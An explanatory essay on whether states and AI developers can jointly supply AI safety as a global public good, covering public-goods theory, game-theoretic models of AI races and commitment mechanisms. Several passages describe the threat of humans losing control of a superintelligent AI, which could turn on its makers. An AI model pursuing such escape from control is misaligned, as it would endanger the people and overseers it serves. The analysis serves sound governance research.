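# International institutions for shared AI safety: can states and AI developers be bound to a common good?

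## What are shared AI safety goods, and who has to supply them?

International institutions for AI safety are the treaties, standing bodies and joint projects through which states, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems, could reduce severe dangers that cross borders. These dangers are that people lose control of a powerful system, that someone uses one to cause mass harm, or that states that fear each other's progress come into conflict. Many of these institutions are still proposals.

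A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and a developer is the company or public body that trains one. Only a few organisations can directly create the dangers these models pose, but an accident could hurt people in countries that had no part in building the model. A precaution that averts the accident protects those people too, whether or not their governments helped pay for it. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and since the 1950s they have studied why voluntary effort tends to supply too little of it. For AI, the practical question is whether states and developers, each following its own interest, can commit themselves to supplying such goods. A commitment here means an undertaking that changes what an actor will later do, because breaking it has become damaging, impossible or unacceptable to that actor.

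### Public goods, clubs and commons

A public good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it leaves as much for everybody else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can shut others out of it. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), illustrates both properties with star-gazing. One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from another's, and when a town dims its lights, its neighbours get a darker sky for free. A global public good has the same properties between countries.

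A good can have both properties, only one, or neither, which gives four kinds of good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), sets out all four with the examples in the third column below.

| Kind of good | Properties | Example outside AI | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Rivalrous, excludable | A cross-border oil reserve | Compute, the processing power that trains and runs models |
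| Club good | Non-rivalrous, excludable | A satellite network | An invention licensed only to members of a joint laboratory |
| Common resource | Rivalrous, non-excludable | Ocean fish stocks | Test questions that anyone can download |
| Public good | Non-rivalrous, non-excludable | A stable climate | A lower risk of an AI catastrophe |

Anyone may use the test questions to measure a model, but a developer whose model trains on the answers spoils the test for everyone else, much as each catch leaves fewer fish for other boats.

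Barrett also points out that excludability often depends on rules. A licence system can close a coastal fishery, but international law forbids closing one on the high seas, even where it would be technically feasible. This matters for AI because much of the knowledge that makes models safer begins inside a company, and someone has to decide to share it.

### Four goods under one name

"AI safety" covers at least four different goods: safety research and evaluation methods, warnings about incidents, restraint from dangerous development, and stability between rival powers. Some fit the definition better than others.

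Safety research produces methods for making models behave as intended and for measuring what they can do. These methods are non-rivalrous, because one laboratory's use of a method does not leave less of it for others. They are less clearly non-excludable, because a company can patent a technique or keep it as a trade secret, and a government can classify it. Blomquist and colleagues regard such barriers as temporary because the field usually publishes its papers and code. That has been true so far, but publishing openly is a choice that companies or states can reverse. The inputs to research, which are compute, funding and skilled people, are both rivalrous and excludable, so a country may have free access to a paper and still lack the staff to apply it.

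Warnings have the same weakness to a greater degree. News that a model has escaped its controls is as useful to the tenth recipient as to the first, but whoever has the news can withhold it. Barrett gives the example of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. The Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret while it spread, so other countries lost the chance to defend themselves. China had no legal obligation to report it, because the International Health Regulations of the time required reports of only plague, cholera and yellow fever. An AI incident register that only members could read would be a club good, however valuable to the members.

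Restraint means not doing something dangerous, such as training a model beyond an agreed level of capability. It meets the definition almost perfectly, because every country benefits when a catastrophe is avoided, and a developer that holds back cannot limit that benefit to its friends. Much the same is true of stability, which means that no power fears a rival's AI programme enough to rush its own or resort to force. Blomquist and colleagues count a low risk of world-scale war among the standard public goods, and countries that took no part in negotiating that peace would still benefit from it.

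Restraint and stability are public by nature, whereas research and warnings become public when somebody publishes them. Blomquist and colleagues make a related distinction between the core good, which is safety itself, and the tools for providing it, which may well be excludable or rivalrous. On their account, if an evaluation method is secret, the resulting safety is still a public good. That seems right, but secrecy reduces the safety that everyone enjoys if the method would have prevented an accident at another company.

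The term "public good" can also be applied too widely. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) objected that Barrett had stretched the concept to cover human rights and bans on cloning, where people disagree about whether the outcome is good. For Anomaly, the concept is useful because some outcomes are recognisably beneficial to everyone, whatever their moral views. Avoiding an AI catastrophe clearly qualifies. "Beneficial AI systems", one of several framings that Blomquist and colleagues collected for discussion, is a weaker candidate, since people differ over what they want AI to do. Even restraint is open to the objection. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which compares possible bodies, acknowledges that perceptions of AI risk vary around the world, and a government that thinks the risk is small will see restraint as a sacrifice with no benefit.

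### Whose effort counts

Knowing that a good is public does not tell anyone who has to supply it. For a long time economists assumed that the amount available was simply the total of what everybody put in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that this is only one possibility. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ stand for the efforts of n actors, and X for the amount of the good that all of them then enjoy:

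- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If three countries make efforts of 5, 3 and 0, everyone gets 8 units of the good under summation, none under the weakest-link rule and 5 under best shot. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a summation good, because a tonne cut anywhere has the same effect on the climate. Disease eradication follows the weakest-link rule, because a disease is not eradicated while it survives anywhere in nature. The polio vaccines were a best-shot good, since laboratories in one country developed them and the whole world uses them.

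Hirshleifer found that undersupply is milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and worse under best shot. The intuition is that under the weakest-link rule, nobody can rely on others' extra effort to make up for their own shortfall. Under best shot, one success serves everyone, so each is tempted to wait for somebody else to achieve it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

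Barrett seems to reach the opposite conclusion about states. He treats many best-shot goods as comparatively easy to supply. If the country that gains most would benefit by more than the full cost of supply, it will probably go ahead, alone if need be, as the United States did with polio vaccines. If only the combined benefits of all countries exceed the cost, they have to coordinate their contributions. Weakest-link goods worry him more, because a single government that cannot or will not do its part can make the whole effort fail. The two views are compatible once one allows for inequality. Equals are strongly tempted to wait for one another, but a country with both the means and an overwhelming stake is much less tempted to wait. And the pressure that keeps people from shirking when a good depends on its weakest link does not help a state that lacks the money to do its share.

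In his 2007 book, Barrett added two more types of good. Mutual restraint depends on countries not doing something, and coordination depends on them doing the same thing, such as adopting a common standard for oil tankers.

### Where the AI goods belong

In safety research, the "best shot" label fits discovery better than the rest of the work, because one published method may serve everyone. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, put the technical problem of controlling superintelligent AI in this class, alongside defence against asteroids. Blomquist and colleagues do the same for breakthroughs in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. They place the writing of safety assessment standards under aggregate effort, because it needs broad participation. Adoption depends on every developer. If nineteen use a method and the twentieth does not,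 the world is still exposed to risk from the twentieth. AI Impacts was also analysing a future in which governments lead the development of AI, and it expected a substantial attempt at the technical problem only if they were not racing one another.

Blomquist and colleagues favour treating warnings as a weakest-link good. They want basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, modelled on disease surveillance. Arguably, though, warnings behave like a summation good, since a country that sets up a reporting system makes everybody somewhat better informed even if its neighbour does not. In the SARS case, however, diligent reporting elsewhere could not have replaced the missing report, which supports the weakest-link label when an incident is grave and only one party knows of it.

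Restraint is the most fragile of the four goods because one reckless developer may undo the restraint of all the others. That makes it a weakest-link good in Hirshleifer's terms and a case of mutual restraint in Barrett's. In the table from Barrett's book that AI Impacts reproduces, weakest-link goods sometimes call for financing, but mutual restraint does not. The weak link in smallpox eradication was a poor country that lacked the means to eliminate the disease, so outside money could help. In frontier AI, it would be a rich and able developer that prefers to go on, and a subsidy for capacity would hardly change its mind. The weakest-link label is also open to dispute, because the value of partial restraint depends on what the models turn out to be able to do. If danger builds up gradually with the number of risky models in use, each act of restraint removes some of it, so partial restraint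 is worth having. If a single model could cause the catastrophe, partial restraint may achieve little beyond delay.

Stability between rivals also depends on mutual restraint, but only a handful of powers have to take part. According to AI Impacts, the central problem is that each government would have to refrain from capturing the benefits of superintelligent AI for itself and trust the others to do the same. Barrett's table lists peacekeeping as a "single best effort" good, which suggests that one strong state or coalition could instead keep order for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues consider a version of this, using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough means and motive to supply a good regardless of what others do. Great powers might enforce safety standards out of self-interest and benefit the rest of the world as a side effect. They also warn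 that such moves, if uncoordinated, can intensify the rivalry, which seems the more likely result between near-equals.

### The claim from Venice

The best-known statement of the public-good idea lumps all of these goods together. It came from the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where computer scientists and governance experts met in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The participants included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and three Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

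IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) holds that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". This argument works for the outcome, since everyone benefits from avoiding a catastrophe that threatens everyone. It does not show that every means to that outcome is a public good, and the statement does not check each one for the two properties of a public good.

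The signatories asked states to set up emergency preparedness, including incident reports and contingency plans, to require developers to show that their most capable models are safe, and to pay for independent research on safety and verification. They also wanted governments to cooperate on AI safety even while competing over capabilities. The published versions of the statement differ on funding. The text that Gardels printed sets an eventual target of a third of AI research and development, while the copy in AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents, has "a significant fraction". Either version implies that the signatories did not expect a single actor's best effort to be enough. The statement carries its signatories' considerable authority, but it does not bind any government.

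### Two reservations from Oxford

The AIGI paper appeared in March 2025 with sixteen authors from institutions in China, Europe, the United States, the Gulf and elsewhere. They take the public-good framing seriously but don't quite endorse it.

Their first reservation is that calling safety everybody's good suggests it is everybody's job, when a few developers and states create most of the risk and hold most of the power to reduce it. The framing could dilute the accountability of those few. It could also be unfair to poorer countries, which have reason to worry that safety rules will slow their access to a technology they did not build. Blomquist and colleagues point to the climate negotiations, where similar worries produced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The objection is strong against the slogan but weaker against the economics, because the definition of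 a public good does not require everyone to contribute equally, and under best shot most actors contribute nothing.

The second, more serious reservation is that safety work can also advance capabilities, and some of it needs advanced capabilities to begin with. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, may help people oversee a system, but it may equally help them build a more powerful and riskier one. The paper classes incident response protocols, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content as separable from capability research. Work on aligning models with human intentions, making them more reliable and supervising systems at scale often is not. In evaluation, ordinary testing protocols are separable, but tests that rely on sophisticated AI reasoning are not.

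This overlap complicates the earlier classification, because publishing a method that improves both safety and capability provides a public good but may also create a hazard. A government may therefore keep the method secret even if it sincerely wants others to be safe. Developers can also use the overlap as a respectable excuse for secrecy that serves their commercial interest, or engage in what the paper calls "safety-washing", describing capability advances in the language of safety. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure to share the principle of a method without its sensitive details. Whether a method remains useful without those details will vary by case.

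### Suppliers, bystanders and the forms of cooperation

The actors fall into two very unequal groups. The first is the small number of developers at the frontier and the states with authority over them, above all the United States and China. Blomquist and colleagues observe that the states with the most advanced AI are also strategic competitors, which leaves little room for a neutral leader. The second group is everyone else, who are exposed to the risk but have little direct control over it. States in this group can still help supply safety by reporting incidents and refusing to become havens for developers that move in search of lighter rules.

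Barrett's theory deals mainly with states, which can tax and regulate their own citizens but face no world government that could do the same to them. In AI, firms hold most of the knowledge and make most of the decisions, so restraint requires states to agree with each other and then hold their own developers to the agreement. Blomquist and colleagues note that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food were national before they became international. That order suits problems that first cause local accidents, but is less suited to problems where the first serious accident might be global.

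Cooperation can take the form of a treaty, a shared body or a joint project. A treaty legally binds the states that join it, as the Montreal Protocol does on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments can also sign non-binding texts, which state only political intentions. A shared body is a permanent organisation with continuing tasks, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the rules on which languages pilots and air traffic controllers must speak. A joint project pools money and people to produce something that members would not build alone, as European states did with CERN, the particle physics laboratory. These forms can overlap (a 1953 treaty founded CERN), but they suit different goods. Treaties are usually used for restraint, shared bodies can collect and pass on warnings, and joint projects fit research that needs one large effort.

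Membership in these institutions is voluntary, so each has to offer states a reason to join. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a joint Safety Project that would share safety findings with the whole world and give members commercially valuable inventions, through collective ownership or cheap licences. The inventions, a club good, would help to pay for the safety findings, a public good, provided that the project's staff could tell the two apart.

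## Why would self-interested states and developers supply too little of them?

### Olson's argument

Political thinkers long assumed that people who share an interest will band together to pursue it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that the members of a large group usually will not, even if all of them would gain. His reasoning needs four premises:

1. Nobody can stop members who contribute nothing from enjoying the good.
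2. Each member pays the full cost of its own contribution but gets only part of the benefit, since the rest goes to the others.
3. The group is so large that nobody notices one missing contribution, so a member who withholds it does not cause others to withhold theirs.
4. Members act in their own interest.

Suppose each of ten countries could build an incident reporting system for 10, and each system is worth 2 to every country, including the one that builds it. If all ten build one, each spends 10 and receives 20. But a country gets back only 2 of the 10 it spends, so it is 8 better off not building a system, however many the others build. If all ten reason this way, none of them builds one. This is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared good while leaving others to pay for it.

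Olson allowed for exceptions. Coercion or private rewards can make it worthwhile to contribute, small groups often do better than large ones, and in a privileged group one member supplies the good regardless of what the others do. If one large country valued its own reporting system at 15, it would build the system alone and the other nine would benefit without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup may also gain by supplying the good on its own. Its members then face their own collective action problem, and they cannot punish outsiders by stopping work without hurting themselves. Developers that jointly paid for safety research would be in this position if a competitor paid nothing.

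The argument fits research and warnings fairly well but fits restraint badly. The third premise fails because the group is so small that everyone would notice if one developer stopped holding back. A large beneficiary also cannot supply a weakest-link good by itself. For example, the United States does not make a Chinese developer cautious by slowing its own developers. Olson's premises also leave out the risk that whoever holds back may let a rival take the lead.

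### A race between two

A small game shows how much this matters. Two developers compete for a prize V, and each can be careful or rush. They split the prize equally if they act alike, but if only one rushes, it takes the whole prize. If either rushes, there is a probability p of a disaster in which both lose L. The table gives the expected payoffs, first in general and then for V = 100 and L = 500.

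| Choices of A and B | Payoffs (A, B) | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | V/2, V/2 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A rushes, B is careful | V − pL, −pL | 75, −25 | 0, −100 |
| Both rush | V/2 − pL, V/2 − pL | 25, 25 | −50, −50 |

At a 5% risk, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by rushing, whether its rival is careful (75 rather than 50) or also rushes (25 rather than −25), so both rush and get 25 each. If both had been careful, they would have got 50 each.

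At a 20% risk, a developer that rushes against a careful rival gets 0, whereas it would get 50 by taking care. Care is now the best reply to care, but rushing is still the best reply to rushing (−50 rather than −100). This is an assurance problem, in which each side prefers to cooperate only if the other does. Mutual care and mutual rushing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. The game changes at the point where a lone rusher gains nothing over mutual care, so V − pL = V/2, or pL = V/2. With these numbers, that is a risk of 10%.

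The two problems need different institutions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer will rush even if it is certain that its rival will be careful, so trust doesn't help and an institution would have to change the payoffs with penalties or rewards. In the assurance problem, each developer already prefers to be careful if its rival is, but lacks confidence that its rival will be. A developer does better by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above V/(2pL), which is 50% when p is 20% and 83% when p is 12%.

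The problem an institution has to solve depends on both players' beliefs about risk. If one developer puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%, the optimist will rush, and the pessimist, expecting this, will rush too. Evidence that brought their estimates together could therefore be as effective as a promise not to rush.

The game assumes that one reckless developer is as dangerous as two. If each instead adds an independent 20% risk, a second reckless developer raises the total risk from 20% to 36%. That second developer gains 50 from its share of the prize but loses 80 in expected damage, so being careful is best whatever the rival does.

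### Does it help to see a rival's progress?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, allowed precautions to vary by degree and the number of competitors to grow. Their model has these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. If µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- s is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
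- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e. If it fails, there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then it has only added ε to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public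 information). Four cases worked out from these formulas show the pattern:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Risk, no information | Risk, private | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk. More teams generally increase it, but they can reduce it slightly when µ is high and each team knows only its own strength (private information), because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win against many others. Risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's strength, including their own. At full enmity, private information is also safer than public information, where teams know everyone's strength, because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay in front. When information is private, only weak teams take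 large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. At low enmity and low µ, however, public information is safer than private, as the last row of the table shows.

This counts against transparency, which many proposals for AI governance take to be an obvious good. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that the result depends on an assumption about luck. Armstrong and colleagues let the team with the highest score win every time. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the weaker side a chance. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' capabilities minus their spending on safety, state 1 wins with probability

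e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and m measures how decisive a small lead is. As m grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is riskier than private information only when m exceeds about 6. At that value, a lead worth half of the whole safety scale wins the race about 95% of the time. In less predictable races openness makes things safer, since cutting corners near a rival buys little and states that find themselves far apart compete less.

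Cold War cases illustrate the model. In the 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile numbers, and the US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind. By the time the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, it had built 40 of its own. After the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, the United States could see that it was a close second, and it hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. These examples fit the theory but do not test it, because they were not drawn from a full list of races. The missile case also involved a bluff, so it supports disclosure that others can check more than openness in general.

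Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that both sides take fewer precautions when the risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. They attribute this to a public-good effect, like the one Olson described, since each state's care then also protects its rival.

The information in both models is about capability. The players choose their safety levels once and cannot react to each other's choices, so neither model can include an inspector who reports whether a rival is being careful. The players in the assurance problem above lack such reports. The case against openness therefore applies much more to rankings of progress than to evidence of restraint.

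### What the newer models assume

Models from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, and most of the difference comes from how they treat catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals capable people at most mental work. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In its model, safety work slows capability growth, so both countries cut it to the minimum. The measure leaves out catastrophe, so the dilemma follows almost directly from the choice of payoffs. The paper's defence is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a later one. That may describe how some governments think, but it hardly justifies their view. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from the US research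 organisation RAND, adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a similar contest and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, let the size of the catastrophe vary. Two states either race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, or pause. A state that races is quicker, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control. The model has four further inputs: the gap in capability, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the outcome is, and the cost C of losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Depending on these, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

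- Preemption: both race.
- Trust: mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, as in the assurance problem.
- Safe Harmony: both pause, whatever the other does.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, but the laggard races on in the hope of overtaking it.

When two equal states compete for a winner-takes-all prize with little uncertainty, Roussel and colleagues' formulas make a mutual pause stable once C reaches about 1.6. From about 8.9, pausing is each state's best choice whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize's value, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. In the model, the dispute therefore depends on magnitudes that nobody has measured. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The states in their game also play only once and assess the catastrophe identically. According to their review of earlier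 work, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes beliefs about costs and timelines in a model that covers both kinds of game.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government to make them. They wrote soon after the head of Anthropic had called for a slower pace. In their model, two firms continuously choose a speed between a full pause and a sprint, rather than choosing only once, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate slower than a sprint. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

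Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. Let λ be the effective disaster rate, a single number that sums up how dangerous a sprint would be. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing, in which both firms keep level with safety, is not an equilibrium, and racing is.
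- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In the low range, both firms earn more if both race than if both pace, so neither wants restraint. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The middle range corresponds to the assurance problem. In the high range, which has no counterpart in the simple game with a single shared risk, a leader gains by pausing briefly even if its rival never slows down, because a period without danger is worth more than the part of the lead it gives up. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and firms are more patient. But if capability starts far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the leader would be exposed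 to disaster while it waited.

Fudenberg and Koh also find a case for transparency. Suppose that firms can hide new models for a fixed period before releasing them. The longer the period, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival responds, so in the middle range pacing survives only if the delay is short. This points the other way from Armstrong and colleagues because these firms can answer what they observe. (How far the prospect of an answer can support an agreement is a question of treaty design.)

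Most of these models explain why there is too little restraint but cover safety research much less. Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as given. So does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, which mentions investment in safety research as an extension. Because nobody in these models chooses how much to spend on safety research, a developer cannot free-ride on a rival's spending.

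### Is there a race, and is a lead decisive?

All of these games assume that each player wants to reach superintelligence first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that this is the prevailing story in the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall et al. judge, however, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, and if the risk is high enough for an assurance problem, American talk of a race, which assumes that China is racing, could lead it to start. In a prisoner's dilemma China's present intentions would matter less, because each side would have reason to rush anyway.

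Intentions are hard to read, and a government's aims may differ from those of its companies. Roussel and colleagues report that sceptics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. So developers may be racing even where states are not. Roussel and colleagues themselves see attitudes moving towards restraint, citing opinion polls, expert warnings and new public AI safety institutes. This evidence of concern does not show how much of a lead any government would give up. Trump's remarks from September 2026, cited by Rendall and colleagues, suggest that his government would give up very little.

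The prize may also be smaller than the racers think. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligent AI. Others expect spies to erase any lead before long. A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If V in the simple game falls from 100 to 40 and L stays at 500, the game becomes an assurance problem at a risk of 4% instead of 10%. But the players act on how large they believe the prize is. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

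### How much of the harm falls on the developer?

A developer that expected to suffer enough from an accident would be careful for its own sake. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield doubted that existing incentives are strong enough. They argued that competition between companies could weaken them further, creating a collective action problem.

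In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a developer bears a larger share of the harm than it probably would in reality. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which put language models through the same race, describes the rules. In each round, two companies choose safe or unsafe development, and unsafe development is one and a half times as fast. The race lasts nine rounds on average. A company that has made unsafe choices risks losing all its earnings, including its prize, while its rival's earnings are unaffected. Leaving that risk aside, each company earns 1 per round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6.

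Over a whole race, two companies that are always safe expect a payoff of 59 each, while two that are always unsafe expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the chance of losing everything. Mutual safety is therefore better for them only if p is above about 13%. Falling behind drove players to unsafe development, even though each company bore the risk of its own choices. The experiment supports the idea that rivalry alone can make developers less careful, but it does not test free-riding on a shared good, because the risk is private.

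Its payoffs can also produce Deadlock, in which both companies are better off when both are reckless, so neither wants an agreement to prevent it. This happens when p is below 13%. Deadlock can't arise in the V, L, p game because speed has no value of its own there. Something similar could happen in frontier AI if early products are valuable and most of the damage falls on outsiders. A company can lose no more than it owns, while an accident could do far more damage than that to the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down because a disaster ends their profits for good. They would have much less reason to slow down for an accident that killed many people but left both firms in business.

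States bear more of the harm than companies do because the victims would include their own citizens. Governments therefore have a reason to hold developers to a standard of care, even if the developers do not want to bind one another. But states, like companies, can disregard deaths abroad.

### Is racing self-defeating?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence while granting two assumptions made by those who favor it. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are rational, understand this and care above all about survival. Even then, the paper argues, a state would have to get past three dangers to win. Its rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would threaten its own makers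 if they lost control of it, and haste would make losing control more likely. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overturn democracy at home.

In the simple game, V and L grow together, because the more complete the victory superintelligence offers, the worse the disaster if control fails. Higher stakes alone are therefore no reason to race. If V and L both double, the switch between racing and restraint stays at the same p. Power concentration also makes winning less valuable to everyone in the winning country except those in charge.

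Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for the assurance problem. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, which is why they think verification can be far from perfect. But these numbers are illustrative, and the 50% and 83% thresholds in the earlier game show that states need much more confidence in their rivals when the dangers look smaller.

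The argument works against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but it does not show that every race is irrational. A government that expects a useful but limited lead and thinks the chance of losing control is small may still be in a prisoner's dilemma. The danger of attack is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think a strike would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving at an explosive rate.

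Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a state that would race despite knowing the risk. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it abstains, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If it regards those two outcomes as equally bad, it will build, even at a risk to human survival. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision without changing the technology.

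## What can an agreement change about those incentives?

China's signature on an agreement would make the United States less inclined to race only if it made a Chinese superintelligence seem less likely. Whether it would depends on what China would lose by signing and then building one anyway.

### Interests, promises and commitments

States sometimes behave alike because each finds the same conduct best for itself, whatever the others do. If no army wants an unreliable AI system in its missile warning network, a treaty against installing one is easy to keep and adds little safety. A promise is a statement about future conduct and, unlike a commitment, may leave the speaker as free as before.

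How much an unenforced promise helps depends on the game. In the two-player race for a prize of 100, with a 5% risk of a disaster in which each side loses 500, both players would gladly promise to be careful and then rush. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* describes the same problem in a model where countries offer to match one another's emission cuts. If countries can go back on their offers, the offers are "cheap talk" and emissions return to where they started.

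At a 20% risk, promises can have more effect. Each player then prefers to be careful if its rival is, so a player that promises to be careful wants to keep its word once the rival believes it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, call such a promise self-committing. It is still weak evidence of what the speaker intends, because a player that meant to rush would also prefer a careful rival (0 rather than −50) and so would make the same promise. In the experiments that Barrett and Dannenberg review, talking nevertheless helped people a great deal in games of this kind. It helped much less reliably in games where each person gained by breaking their word.

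### How a promise comes to bind

The most direct method is to change the payoffs, for example by having each state deposit a bond that it forfeits if it rushes. At a 5% risk, a bond above 25 makes care a state's best choice when its rival is also careful, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. A bond above 50 makes care the best choice whatever the rival does. The difficulty is finding someone both states would trust to hold the money and judge breaches.

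Better information doesn't change the payoffs of a single round, but it shortens the time a cheater can benefit before others respond. It can also reassure a state that would be careful if it knew its rival was being careful too.

Domestic law can bind developers more firmly than international law binds states. Barrett (1998) points out in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that where the law allows firms to cooperate, they can write a contract and a court will enforce it. Two developers in California could bind each other this way if competition law permitted it. A Californian developer and a Chinese one would probably need their governments to agree first, and each government would then have to legislate at home. Such laws also constrain the governments that pass them, since a government has to repeal or ignore them before its developers can break the treaty.

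Reputation matters because states need partners on other issues. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give the example of the treaty that restricted American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. They argue that the United States would have made a limited military or political response to a new Soviet missile defence if there had been no treaty, but that building one while the treaty was in force would have provoked hostility on all issues and damaged cooperation for a long time.

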